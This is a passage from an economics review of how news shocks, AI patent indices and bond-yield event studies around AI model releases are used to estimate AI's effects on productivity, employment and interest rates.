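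Studies that measure technology directly also disagree about hours. In *The Response of Hours to a Technology Shock*, Christiano and colleagues used an earlier version of the same technology series and concluded that hours rise. Most of the estimates show a short-run fall, but the result is too sensitive to how hours are modelled for a firm prediction about AI.

### News and surprise improvements

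All these studies look for changes in technology itself. A *news shock* is new information about technology that will raise productivity later. A surprise improvement raises productivity as soon as anyone learns of it, so nobody can act on it in advance.

The literature often represents the difference by splitting the logarithm of technology into a temporary part $s_t$ and a permanent part $p_t$:

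$$s_t = \phi s_{t-1} + e^{\text{surprise}}_t$$
$$\Delta p_t = g + \rho\,\Delta p_{t-1} + e^{\text{news}}_{t-k}$$

Here $g$ sets the normal growth of technology, and $\phi$ and $\rho$, both between 0 and 1, determine how long each effect persists. People learn the news $k$ quarters before it affects technology. If $k$ is 12 and $\rho$ is 0.5, a news shock of 1 per cent has no effect on productivity for three years, then raises it by 1 per cent at first and 2 per cent eventually. Some economists also allow $k$ to be zero, because an invention can be useful at once and also signal larger improvements to come, as may well be true of a new AI model.

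News about future technology can affect the economy before productivity changes. Households that expect higher incomes spend more, and firms that expect better returns invest. If the technology then disappoints, spending falls, so the economy can boom and bust without any change in productivity. Productivity gains can also take decades to arrive. Görtz, Gunn and Lubik (2025), in *What Can News Shocks Tell Us About the Effects of AI?*, give the example of horizontal drilling, which inventors were patenting in the 1930s, long before fracking became profitable.

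### News in share prices

Paul Beaudry and Franck Portier revived interest in news shocks in 2006 with a VAR containing TFP and a share price index. They defined news as the part of an unexpected share price movement that is unrelated to current TFP. Suppose shares rise 5 per cent more than forecast in a quarter when TFP is also above forecast, and a TFP surprise of that size usually comes with a 2 per cent rise in shares. The remaining 3 per cent counts as news.

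The method assumes that only technology news moves share prices independently of current TFP. Beaudry and Portier supported this by identifying a shock in a second way, as the one that has no immediate effect on TFP but explains its long-run movements, and showing that the two shocks were nearly the same. Share price surprises therefore tended to precede changes in TFP. In their estimates, the economy expands in anticipation, before TFP rises.

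But share prices also move with interest rates, taxes and investors' moods. Researchers can exclude much of this movement by looking only at the days around known events, such as AI model releases. The two-variable model is also hard to extend. According to *When Creativity Strikes* (Miranda-Agrippino, Hacioglu and Bluwstein, 2020), Kurmann and Mertens later showed that the method has no unique solution when the VAR contains more variables.

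### The shock that best explains later TFP

Robert Barsky and Eric Sims (2011) searched for news in TFP itself. A researcher can separate the forecast errors of a VAR into shocks in many ways, each of which gives a different candidate for the news shock. For each candidate, let $\theta_h$ be the response of TFP after $h$ quarters to a shock of typical size. The share of the uncertainty about TFP $H$ quarters ahead that comes from the candidate is

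$$\text{share}_H = \frac{\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2 + \ldots + \theta_H^2}{\text{variance of the forecast error for TFP at horizon } H}$$

Barsky and Sims used an approach called *max-share* identification. They considered only candidates with $\theta_0 = 0$, so that TFP does not respond at once, and chose the one with the largest shares of TFP's forecast error variance over horizons from 0 to 40 quarters. If the forecast error ten years ahead has a variance of 4 and a candidate accounts for 2.4 of it, its share at that horizon is 60 per cent.

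This approach assumes that only current surprises and technology news drive TFP. Cascaldi-Garcia and Vukotić (2019), in *Patent-Based News Shocks*, repeat a warning from Barsky and Sims that the news shock would also include anything else that affects productivity with a delay, such as a change in research spending or a shift of resources between firms.

Barsky and Sims found that hours fall after good news about future technology and that output falls at first, which contradicts the idea that such news causes booms. In their estimates, TFP rises quickly to a new level, so the later growth in output could come from the better technology itself and not from people anticipating it.

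### Patent applications without the forecasts

Miranda-Agrippino and colleagues began with patent applications, because an inventor usually applies years before a technology spreads. The US patent office takes about two years to decide on an application. Firms also apply for more patents in good times, so the raw count is partly a measure of the business cycle. To remove that part, they ran a regression on quarterly data:

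$$pa_t = c + \sum_{j=1}^{4}\gamma_j\, pa_{t-j} + \beta_1' F_{t,1} + \beta_4' F_{t,4} + \sum_{j=0}^{2}\delta_j'\,\eta_{t-j} + z_t$$

The left side is the growth of patent applications. The terms $F_{t,1}$ and $F_{t,4}$ are professional forecasts of unemployment, inflation, business investment and profits, one quarter and one year ahead. The forecasters know only the previous quarter's data, so the forecasts reflect what people expected before the new applications arrived. The variables in $\eta$ measure changes in monetary and tax policy. These controls explain about half of the variation in patent growth. The remainder, $z_t$, is the instrument used to identify the part of a VAR's forecast errors that comes from technology news.

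The exclusion assumption is that no shock except current technology news affects the economy through $z_t$. It does not require TFP to stay flat at first, or news to explain most of TFP later, so both can be results rather than assumptions. In a VAR with 16 variables, share prices jump immediately while TFP barely moves for years. For a news shock that eventually raises TFP by 1 per cent at an annual rate, output peaks almost 0.5 per cent higher after about two years, and investment 1.5 per cent higher. Hours dip for the first two or three quarters but rise by the second year. In an earlier version of *When Creativity Strikes*, TFP stayed flat for four years and peaked after six to seven.

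The shock explains about 11 per cent of business-cycle variation in output and 13 per cent in hours. The published version, *Patents, News, and Business Cycles*, describes this contribution as modest.

Changes in patent law are a possible weakness. In 1995, new rules led inventors to file some applications early, which produced a large spike in the data. Miranda-Agrippino and colleagues regard the spike as useful because the state of the economy did not cause it. But filing an application a few months early to beat a deadline does not add new technology. Their results hardly changed when they used only data from after the spike, though this left few observations.

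Counting patent applications also gives a trivial patent the same weight as a major one. Cascaldi-Garcia and Vukotić instead used granted patents and weighted each one by how much the owner's share price moved around the announcement of the grant. They found that TFP stays flat for about six quarters after the shock, which explains about 20 per cent of TFP's variation after five years. Output, investment and hours rise immediately. Inflation also rises, whereas Miranda-Agrippino and colleagues found that prices fall by about 0.3 per cent after two years. The two measures therefore imply different responses from a central bank. Both cover all technology, but researchers have since applied the approach to AI patents alone.

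### When firms know more than the model

All three methods depend on invertibility, the condition that the VAR's variables reveal the shock. This condition fails when firms act on information that those variables do not reflect, a problem economists call *foresight*.

Suppose productivity growth is the sum of a surprise improvement today and news that firms received eight quarters ago. A model that contains only productivity cannot separate the two, so the researcher treats both as surprises. Suppose also that the two are equally large on average and that a true surprise raises investment by 2 per cent. Firms have already responded to the old news, so it has no further effect on investment. The researcher then estimates a response of 1 per cent instead of 2, and misses the investment firms made when the news arrived.

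Adding share prices to the model solves only part of the problem, because moods also affect share prices. If moods cause three times as much of the variance in share prices as news does, news accounts for only 1 percentage point of a 4 per cent surprise in share prices on average. The researcher also needs variables that respond to news and moods in different proportions, such as consumption, investment or surveys of expectations.

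Economists can test whether a VAR is missing information by summarising many economic series in a few common factors and checking whether past values of these factors predict the VAR's errors. Miranda-Agrippino and colleagues first used a five-variable VAR, which failed this test. In that model the news shock explained about 80 per cent of the variation in output and consumption, which they considered implausible. The 16-variable model passed, and in it the news shock explained between 11 and 13 per cent of the variation over the business cycle. They attribute the inflated figures partly to the missing information and partly to the extreme persistence of the variables in the small model.

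Passing the test shows only that the public data contain no obvious information that the VAR is missing. The authors accept that an inventor has the idea before filing the patent. Similarly, an AI company can know what an unreleased model can do months before investors find out, and may already be ordering chips for its successor. A VAR of public data would therefore date the news too late. Eric Sims showed in 2012 that the error can still be small if the variables in the VAR reveal most of what firms know.

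### The Richmond Fed's application to AI

Görtz and colleagues applied this approach to AI in an April 2025 brief for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. They treat the arrival of AI as a TFP news shock that reached households and firms when ChatGPT was released.

Their VAR has ten variables, including TFP, GDP, investment, employment, share prices and the Federal Reserve's interest rate, and uses quarterly US data from 1984 to 2019. They use the max-share method with a horizon of ten years and assume that TFP does not respond immediately. After the shock, TFP barely moves for several quarters, begins to rise after two to three years and peaks after about ten. GDP, consumption, investment and employment rise much sooner.

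The estimates use no data on generative AI, since the sample ends three years before ChatGPT. The authors call the exercise a thought experiment and say that it cannot determine the size of the effect, but they conclude that AI news should lead to a substantial and widespread rise in TFP and the other aggregates. The method does not support the word "substantial", because it leaves the size of the shock unspecified.

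The brief also dates ChatGPT's release to December 2023, about a year late. This error does not affect the estimated responses, but it does affect the timing of a forecast based on them. Counted from the actual release in November 2022, the forecast implies that TFP should have begun to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Utilisation-adjusted TFP instead fell over the year to mid-2026. This is only weak evidence against the forecast, because it covers one year of a volatile series.

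### Whether AI news resembles earlier news

The max-share method selects shocks that preceded changes in TFP. Technologies that seemed promising but never changed TFP have little influence on the estimates. Applying the estimated responses to AI therefore assumes that AI will raise productivity. Görtz and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty, noting that a boom caused by news can look like one caused by ordinary demand until TFP rises. They add that if the expectations prove too optimistic, the disappointment would act as bad news and undo some of the early gains.

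*The Changing Nature of Technology Shocks*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Görtz, Gunn and Lubik, 2024), estimates the same VAR separately for 1954–1983 and 1984–2019. It chooses the shock that best explains TFP ten years ahead, without requiring the shock's immediate effect on TFP to be zero. TFP responded almost identically in the two periods, rising significantly only after eleven quarters, but hours fell in the first period and rose in the second. An economist who used the earlier estimates in 1984 to predict the effects of the coming computer boom would have been about right on when productivity would rise, but would have wrongly predicted a fall in hours.

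To find out why, they combined the VAR coefficients from one period with the shock variances from the other. The responses hardly changed, so the difference came from how the economy reacted rather than from the shocks. In their economic model, this is mainly due to changes in how firms build up knowledge and to a central bank that responded more firmly to inflation. Both could change again with AI, so the brief's prediction of higher employment is less secure than its prediction of a slow rise in TFP.

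The effect also depends on which goods the technology improves. In *Sector-Specific Technical Change*, Basu, Fernald and colleagues (2013) separated technology for making investment goods from technology for making consumption goods. Improvements in investment-goods technology sharply reduced hours, investment, consumption and output, while improvements in consumption-goods technology were generally expansionary. AI includes both, since a cheaper way to make AI chips improves an investment good and an AI tutor for households improves a consumption good. Their estimates concern technology that had already improved, and news of a coming improvement may have different effects. For example, a firm that expects much cheaper chips next year has a reason to delay buying them, but a firm that expects better software for today's chips has a reason to order now.

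## AI patents as a measure of AI shocks

Two studies have applied the patent method to AI alone, one with US data and one with British data. Both find that a surprise rise in AI patenting leads to higher productivity, employment and wages. The productivity gains arrive after some years in the US estimates but within three months in the British ones. Weak productivity figures today are compatible with large later gains from AI if the US timing is right, but if the British timing is right, gains from recent AI should already be visible.

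### The AI content of US patents

*The macroeconomic effects of AI innovation* (Gazzani and Natoli, 2024) uses a dataset from the US patent office, whose machine-learning models scored each patent between 0 and 1 in eight fields of AI, including machine learning, computer vision and AI hardware. A patent's AI score is the average of the eight, and a month's *AI intensity* is the average AI score of all patents filed that month. AI intensity reached about 5 per cent in 2019. A simpler measure counts patents that scored above 0.5 as AI patents, and these made up 16 per cent of the patents filed that year.

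A boom that raises all kinds of patenting in proportion leaves this average unchanged. However, AI intensity can rise simply because other patenting falls. Suppose inventors file 1,000 patents in a month, with 50 entirely about AI and 950 unrelated to it, so that intensity is 5 per cent. If the unrelated filings then fall to 855 while AI filings stay at 50, intensity rises to 5.5 per cent. Gazzani and Natoli found similar effects after controlling for the total number of patents, so falls in other patenting probably don't explain their results.

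They estimate local projections on monthly data from 1980 to 2019, for horizons of up to five years. The controls include the past twelve months of the outcome and of AI intensity, so the estimates measure the response to the part of AI intensity that the previous year's data do not predict. The identifying assumption is that this part does not react to the economy within the same month. This is reasonable for sudden events, since a patent application takes time to prepare, but less so for anticipated changes, because a firm that foresees a boom next year can file now.

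Gazzani and Natoli tested the assumption in slides from October 2024. Neither professional forecasts nor seven factors summarising a large set of US economic series helped predict AI intensity once its own past values were included. TFP and the number of patents did, but they added almost nothing to the explained variation. Gazzani and Natoli also compared the unpredicted part of AI intensity with 18 published series of economic shocks. Only one correlation was significant at the 5 per cent level, about what chance would produce.

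AI patents had a correlation of −0.21 with Barsky and Sims's technology news, and correlations of 0.02 and −0.06 with two other news series. This is a little awkward for the study, because if AI patents contained much news about future productivity, they should be positively correlated with news series estimated from productivity and share prices. Perhaps AI was too small a part of technology before 2020 for a positive correlation to appear.

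### What followed a rise in AI intensity

Industrial production, employment and wages rise about two years after the shock. Consumer prices fall slightly, mostly because high-tech durable goods become cheaper. Utilisation-adjusted TFP also responds late and is highest after five years, the longest horizon estimated, so the true peak could come later.

In their November 2024 slides, Gazzani and Natoli find that AI shocks account for about 20 per cent of the variation in industrial production and consumer prices at the five-year horizon. They call AI's contribution "not trivial", though they had concluded in their October slides that AI was not a major driver of the US economy.

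Employment rises overall, with larger gains for people with more education. In data for 2006–2019, job openings and layoffs both rise, though openings rise more, and fewer people quit. Gazzani and Natoli interpret this as firms replacing some of their staff with people whose skills complement AI. That may be right, but workers usually quit more often when jobs are plentiful, and the sample contains only one recession, which was exceptionally deep.

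The effects on employment and wages do not differ significantly between sectors more and less exposed to AI, although wages seem to grow somewhat more in the less exposed sectors. Gazzani and Natoli interpret this similarity as a sign of large general equilibrium effects, which comparisons between sectors cannot detect.

The top tenth's share of wealth rises and the bottom half's share falls, and both changes last. Labour income also shifts temporarily from the bottom quarter towards the top tenth. The shares of total income barely move. In absolute terms, income rises in all groups, while wealth does not.

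### The British instrument

Evgenidis and Fasianos (2025), in *AI News Shocks and the Macroeconomy*, studied 542,977 patents filed with the UK patent office between 1982 and 2022. They trained a classifier to identify AI patents from their text and counted them by quarter. Like Miranda-Agrippino and colleagues, they then removed the part of patent growth that past filings and economic forecasts predict, and used the remainder as an instrument. The forecasts come from the Bank of England and cover GDP growth and inflation one, four and eight quarters ahead. The instrument covers 102 quarters, from the third quarter of 1997, when the forecasts of GDP growth begin, to the end of 2022.

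The instrument then identifies an AI news shock in a Bayesian VAR with nine variables and four lags, estimated on data from 1971 to 2022. This external-instrument approach requires that the shock can be recovered from the VAR's variables.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of AI | Average AI score of all patents filed | Growth in the number of AI patents filed |
| Method | Local projections | Bayesian VAR with four lags |
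| TFP | Rises late, highest after five years | Rises at once, by up to 0.15% |
| Output | Industrial production rises after about two years | GDP peaks 0.3% higher after about six quarters |
| Jobs | Employment rises after about two years | Unemployment falls, lowest after about two years |
| Wages | Rise after about two years | Rise at once and stay higher |
| Consumer prices | Fall slightly | No significant change |
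| Share prices | Rise late | Rise at once |

UK investment also rises, by 0.6 per cent at its peak. These figures are for a shock of typical size (one standard deviation). For comparison, Evgenidis and Fasianos cite peak TFP effects of 0.25 to 0.40 per cent in studies of news about technology in general.

The shock explains 7 to 9 per cent of the variation in TFP. After six years it explains about 16 per cent of the variation in GDP, 14 per cent in investment and 12 per cent in unemployment and hours. These shares are surprisingly large. Miranda-Agrippino and colleagues attributed only about 11 per cent of business-cycle variation in US output to news about all technologies together. The estimates cover different countries and horizons, but it would be odd if AI alone had mattered more than technology as a whole in a period when few firms used AI.

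A weak instrument could produce erratic results of this kind. Evgenidis and Fasianos defend the relevance of theirs with a test showing that the controls jointly predict AI patents. That result justifies removing the forecasts, but relevance requires the residual to be correlated with the VAR's forecast errors, and the paper gives no measure of that correlation. (An F-statistic of 6.4 in its appendix refers to the regression that constructs the instrument.) A second test finds that the Bank's forecasts do not predict the instrument. This result was guaranteed, because the residual from a regression is uncorrelated with the regression's explanatory variables by construction.

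### Results by sector

Evgenidis and Fasianos also assigned each patent to the industry where inventors of that kind of technology tend to work. About 59 per cent of the AI patents come from manufacturing, mainly from makers of computers and electronics. Information and professional services account for most of the rest.

AI patents from services explain about 8 per cent of the variation in TFP, compared with about 5 per cent for those from manufacturing. Manufacturing patents explain more of the variation in GDP, at 23 per cent after six years compared with 12 per cent for services patents. All AI patents together explain only 16 per cent of the variation in GDP, so the two sector shocks must overlap a good deal, possibly because both reflect something that affects patenting across sectors.

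The results do not show which industries benefit from AI. If a computer maker patents a system for reading medical scans, the patent counts towards manufacturing even though hospitals will use it.

### How many of the British patents are about AI

Evgenidis and Fasianos read 1,165 patents themselves and labelled 550 of them as AI. They trained the classifier on three quarters of this sample and tested it on the remaining 291 patents. It correctly identified 127 of the 150 AI patents, a recall of 0.847, and wrongly flagged 33 of the 141 others, a false-positive rate of 0.234. About 79 per cent of the patents it flagged were AI patents.

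That 79 per cent applies to a sample in which about half the patents concern AI. Ordinary patents are mostly about other things, which gives the classifier many more chances to raise a false alarm. Let $\pi$ be the true share of AI among all the UK patents. If the error rates from the test carry over, the share that the classifier flags is

$$f = 0.847\,\pi + 0.234\,(1 - \pi)$$

The classifier flagged about 190,000 of the 542,977 patents, so $f$ is 0.350. Solving for $\pi$ gives a true share of 0.189. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged patent really concerns AI is then

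$$\frac{0.847 \times 0.189}{0.350} = 0.46$$

On these figures, about 87,000 of the flagged patents concern AI and 103,000 do not. These counts are imprecise because the false-positive rate comes from only 141 patents. Sampling error alone allows a rate between about 17 and 31 per cent, so the share of flagged patents that concern AI could be anywhere between a fifth and two thirds.

The total of 190,000 also conflicts with the paper's own chart, in which AI patents make up slightly over 10 per cent of filings in 2003 and approach 30 per cent only in 2022. *AI News Shocks, Patents and the Macroeconomy* (Evgenidis and Fasianos, 2025), a later summary of the study, repeats these shares. A total of 190,000 would be 35 per cent of all filings, which is impossible if every yearly share is below 30 per cent. Even a constant 30 per cent would give only about 163,000 patents.

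The chart also conflicts with the classifier's test results. With a false-positive rate of 23.4 per cent, the classifier would flag nearly a quarter of patents in a year with no AI patents, so a share of 10 per cent should be impossible. If the chart is right, the classifier must wrongly flag a much smaller share of ordinary patents than it did in the test, and the calculation above is too pessimistic. With a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, for example, 89 per cent of the flagged patents would be genuine in 2022 but only 53 per cent in 2003, so the early part of the series would still be a poor measure of AI.

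Random counting errors would only weaken the instrument. False positives are a more serious problem because they are patents for other technologies, so the estimated "AI shock" also includes news about those technologies. The classifier also relies partly on patent lawyers' vocabulary, including "embodiments", "disclosure" and "plurality". If such words became more common over time, the measured share of AI patents would rise even if the true share did not. Evgenidis and Fasianos report that a different classifier and a stricter cutoff gave very similar responses, which is somewhat reassuring, but they do not publish those results.

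### What the US scores count as AI

The US data also contain errors. Gazzani and Natoli used the original version of the patent office's dataset, which the office has since improved. Pairolero, Toole and colleagues (2025) checked a set of patents that the two versions classified differently. In this set, only half of the patents that the original labelled as AI were truly AI patents, and it identified only 21 per cent of the true AI patents. The original must be more accurate overall, because these were the difficult cases. *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents* also finds substantial limitations in the widely used methods.

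The dataset's definition of AI matters more for the interpretation. Gazzani and Natoli list the average score in each of the eight fields. Planning and control and knowledge processing together make up just over half of the total. Machine learning and natural language processing, the fields closest to today's chatbots, make up about 12 per cent. A rise in AI intensity could therefore come mainly from systems that schedule deliveries or apply fixed rules to a database.

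Under a narrower definition, AI patents are far fewer and more recent. The Chicago Fed's *Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom* (2026) identifies AI patents from keywords in their titles and counts about 50 US applications a year until 2015, then nearly 600 in 2019. By contrast, the 16 per cent of filings classed as AI in Gazzani and Natoli's data amounts to tens of thousands of patents a year. On the narrow definition, there was hardly any AI that could have caused a shock during most of their sample.

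AI intensity began to grow faster in the second half of the 1990s, when computers and the internet were also spreading through the US economy. Gazzani and Natoli removed trends from their measure in several ways and found similar effects. Removing trends accounts for a steady common rise, but other digital inventions that arrived at the same time as AI patents could still explain part of the gain in TFP.

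The Chicago Fed's results also suggest caution about economy-wide effects. Five years after a typical AI patent, the firm that filed it has 0.3 per cent higher TFP, 0.8 per cent more employees and 1 per cent more revenue. These are correlations, and growing firms may file more patents. When the Chicago Fed aggregated firms into sectors, it found no significant effect on employment, capital or TFP after five years. The sector-level employment estimates were about as large as the firm-level ones but much less precise, so they do not rule out a gain.

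### Why the gains come late in one study and at once in the other

Evgenidis and Fasianos attribute the immediate rise in UK productivity to the speed at which software spreads. A firm can install a new algorithm within weeks, whereas a new semiconductor may need a new factory. Their best evidence is that when they repeated the analysis with the patents the classifier did not flag, TFP did not respond significantly for the first four quarters and rose only later. Patents wrongly flagged as AI therefore cannot easily explain the immediate jump, since mixing in other technologies should delay the response.

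However, US firms can install software just as quickly, and US TFP still responds late. Evgenidis and Fasianos cite research in which workers became more productive as soon as they received an AI tool, but a company may file its patent long before it has a product to sell. Other firms can't learn from the application straight away either, because patent offices normally publish it about 18 months after the first filing. Until late 2000, the US office published only granted patents. Both studies nevertheless treat the filing date as the date when the public learns of an invention. Secrecy might help explain why US share prices respond late, but it makes an immediate rise in UK share prices and productivity harder to explain.

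Another possibility is that firms file after they have started to use an invention. Productivity and patents would then rise together because the patents record progress already made. *AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) finds that firms which install AI products go on to patent more than other firms, so some patents do follow the use of AI. But this explanation does not fit the difference between the countries very well. UK law generally refuses a patent for an invention that its owner has already made public, while US law gives the owner a year to file after disclosure. Filing after public use should therefore be more common in the United States, yet the response is slower there. Firms in both countries could still use an invention secretly before they file.

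The immediate response could also come from business-cycle influences that remain in the UK instrument. The instrument is based on growth in the number of AI patents, so anything that raises all patenting also raises it, unless past filings or the Bank's forecasts predict the change. The US measure averages across all patents, so such movements mostly cancel out. Evgenidis and Fasianos ran several relevant checks.

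| Change to the UK analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Control for tax and monetary policy shocks | Some responses are later and weaker, and inflation falls |
| Control for growth in non-AI patents | GDP, consumption, wages and hours fall at first, and unemployment does not change |
| End the sample in 2007 | Output, hours and investment barely respond at first, while consumption and wages fall |
| Weight patents by later citations | Effects are mostly smaller |
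| Use TFP adjusted for utilisation, 1998–2020 | TFP still jumps, then settles about 0.05% higher |

When non-AI patenting grows by an extra percentage point, AI patenting grows by an extra 0.94 points in the same quarter, because of misclassification, shared technology or the business cycle. Once the instrument controls for this common movement, the immediate boom in output and hours disappears. Evgenidis and Fasianos suggest that the initial dip reflects workers displaced by AI. A simpler reading is that part of the original boom came from factors that affect all patenting.

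The jump in TFP is more robust. It remains after adjusting for utilisation, in a sample that ends before most of the pandemic's effects. But the paper reports only 68 per cent error bands, and 90 per cent bands would be about 1.6 times as wide. The paper also uses local projections, which produce effects of similar size that are statistically insignificant at longer horizons. These local projections don't test the immediate jump, because they take the first-quarter response directly from a VAR.

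The US estimates deserve more weight on timing because they use a measure of AI that is less sensitive to general swings in patenting, and a TFP series that is adjusted for utilisation throughout. The slow response also agrees with what Görtz and colleagues found for technology news in general. The UK results are better evidence that AI patents coincide with good economic conditions than that AI raises productivity within three months.

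### AI that patents do not record

Companies keep many of their AI methods as trade secrets, since a patent would reveal them to competitors. Patents therefore miss some advances in technology. If an AI company keeps a better training method secret and sells the resulting model, its customers' productivity can rise without any patent. Evgenidis and Fasianos argue that secrecy does not matter for their purpose, because a secret is not public news. Patents also miss openly published work. Gazzani and Natoli acknowledge that AI depends heavily on open-source software, which may never appear in a patent application.

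If firms shifted from patenting to secrecy, the drop in patents would look like a slowdown in AI, and a rise in defensive patenting would look like a breakthrough. Weighting patents by citations makes major advances count for more. This helps with older patents but undervalues recent ones, which have had little time to be cited. This is why the weighted UK series falls towards the end of the sample, just as AI research was accelerating.

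Generative AI is almost entirely absent from both studies. The US sample ends in 2019 and the UK sample in December 2022, one month after the release of ChatGPT. *From AI investment to GDP growth* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), co-written by one of the two economists behind the US study, says a definitive assessment of generative AI's long-run effect on productivity is premature and treats earlier waves of AI as a source of partial insights.

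Researchers can extend the record by combining patents with more recent indicators. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation* (Abo-Zaid, 2026), for instance, combines AI patents with investment and data-centre activity in an index that runs to 2025. Such an index captures more of the current boom, but investment responds quickly to profits, interest rates and demand, so the index is harder to treat as a shock than patent filings are.

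## AI model releases as events, and the response of bond yields

The patent studies end just as generative AI begins. Model releases cover the years since, and each happens on a known day, so economists can compare financial prices shortly before and after it. Long-term US interest rates have tended to fall around releases from the leading AI companies. This is puzzling if the releases are good news for growth, because in standard theory faster expected growth raises interest rates.

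### How a financial event study works

An *event study* measures how an outcome changes in a short window around dated events and compares this with its changes around ordinary dates. Financial prices suit this method because they depend on what investors expect over many years. A new model may take years to affect productivity, but the price of a thirty-year bond can change as soon as investors revise their expectations.

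A single release reveals little, because prices also respond to all the other news of those days. Write $\Delta_i$ for the price change around release $i$, $\theta$ for the average effect of a release and $v_i$ for the effect of other news. The average change over $N$ releases is

$$\bar{\Delta} = \theta + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i$$

With many releases, the last term approaches the average change on ordinary dates, which the researcher can subtract. This works only if no other news arrives systematically on the same dates. Some releases can fall near a bank failure or a weak jobs report without invalidating the method, but it fails if, for example, AI companies tend to wait for calm markets before they release a model.

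Researchers also have to choose how many days around a release to include. Taboga (2026) compares how financial markets reacted to the releases of two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after usage data and outside analyses had circulated, so a one-day window would have missed most of the reaction. Markets responded to Kimi K3 almost immediately in July 2026, but during the same few days companies were reporting earnings, investors were revaluing chipmakers, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga therefore does not treat the price changes as effects of the releases.

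Longer windows catch slow reactions but add noise. In recent years, the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds has typically moved by roughly 0.06 percentage points a day. At that rate, random movements build up to about 0.33 points over 31 trading days. Averaging over 30 separate windows reduces this to 0.06 points. With 61-day windows, the average is uncertain by about 0.09 points, so an effect of 0.10 points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

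Investors can also learn different things from different releases. The S&P 500 index of large US companies fell by 1.5 per cent in both of Taboga's windows, but individual shares reacted differently. Nvidia, the chipmaker, fell by 17 per cent after R1, which DeepSeek said had been very cheap to train. It fell by only 4.6 per cent after Kimi K3, which had no such cost advantage, while the rival Chinese developer Zhipu AI fell by 35 per cent. Taboga interprets R1 as having changed expectations about demand for chips, and Kimi K3 as having signalled a new competitor.

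### Thirty releases and the Treasury market

The main study of interest rates is Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, updated July 2026). It uses US government bonds because share prices are ambiguous. A share can rise because investors expect higher profits or because they value future money more. A bond's payments are fixed, so if default risk is constant, its price reflects only how investors value future money. A higher price means a lower *yield*, which is the annual return to someone who buys the bond and holds it to maturity.

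The sample contains 30 release dates, from ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. All are major releases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, the four companies most consistently near the top of the public leaderboard Arena. Andrews and Farboodi look at 15 or 30 trading days (about three or six weeks) on each side of a release. They chose long windows partly because outside experts often see a model early. The evaluator METR, for instance, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public.

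On average, Treasury yields at some maturities fall by more than 0.10 percentage points around an AI model release and are still lower six weeks after it. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), the first version of the study, found a fall of more than 0.12 points for releases in 2023 and 2024. The decline begins 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Leaks could explain this, but releases could also tend to follow falls in yields that began for other reasons.

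Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so many windows overlap. Thirty windows of 61 days contain 1,830 days, while the whole sample has only about 800 trading days. To separate overlapping releases, Andrews and Farboodi regress the daily change in the yield on indicators for the days around each one:

$$\Delta y_t = \sum_{\tau}\sum_{j=-b}^{b} \alpha_j\, 1\{t = \tau + j\} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\tau$ runs over the release dates, $b$ is 15 or 30, and the indicator equals one when day $t$ is $j$ trading days after a release. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February. Since 28 February was four trading days after the first release and one after the second, the two releases together contribute $\alpha_4 + \alpha_1$ to that day's yield change in the regression. The sum of all the $\alpha_j$ is the total change over the window.

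This correction solves the overlap problem only if every release has the same effect and the effects add together. Equal effects are unlikely, since R1 and Kimi K3 affected different companies. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge the difficulty but consider an imperfect correction better than none.

### Could the fall be chance?

Andrews and Farboodi use two tests designed for small samples. One is a *permutation test*, in which they replace the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the number of dates in each year the same, and repeat the analysis 5,000 times. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the real one if releases have no effect. This test assumes that release dates are as good as random within a year, which is doubtful if companies react to each other. In November 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Google all released models within a week.

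The *time-shift test* keeps the release dates fixed and slides the yield series up to 199 trading days earlier or later. This preserves the clustering of releases, but it assumes yield changes behave the same way throughout the period. It also needs 199 days of data after the last release, so it can use only 22 of the 30 dates.

Testing many maturities makes a fluke more likely, so the corrected p-values come from comparing the largest change at any maturity with the largest change in each artificial sample.

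| Releases | Days on each side | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 with earlier AI forecasts | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 with earlier AI forecasts | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 with later AI forecasts | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 with later AI forecasts | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The evidence for all releases together is moderate, with only one of the four p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. Doubling the better window's p-values to correct for choosing between two windows gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test.

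The evidence is stronger for releases that seemed to be good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi classified each release using a forecast from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. The forecast was for when someone will announce a general AI system that can pass a demanding conversation test, control a robot and do well on several knowledge tests. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the releases where it moved earlier. After doubling to account for the choice of window, the p-values are 0.014 and 0.060.

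A significant fall in one group and an insignificant one in the other do not prove that the groups differ. A more direct check is whether yields fell most when forecasts moved earliest. In the shorter window, the rank correlation between the two is 0.50 for ten-year Treasury bonds and 0.61 for inflation-protected ones, with a corrected p-value of 0.003. In the longer window, the correlation is weak (p = 0.441), perhaps because the extra weeks mostly add unrelated news.

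The result does not depend on any single date. GPT-4 and the first Claude model came out in March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which could also have lowered yields. The result does lose statistical significance when certain sets of two or three dates are removed. The fall in yields around the 17 good-news releases remains significant at long maturities when the comparison dates are Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, inflation reports or Treasury auctions.

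Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price moved unusually around the model releases, which is odd if the releases changed expectations about the whole economy. Comparing companies with each other removes market-wide noise and makes the response easier to see. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measures how closely each company's shares have tracked growth in AI use. The companies whose shares tracked it most closely outperformed those whose shares tracked it least by 1.7 per cent in the five days around releases from leading developers.

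### From interest rates to expected growth

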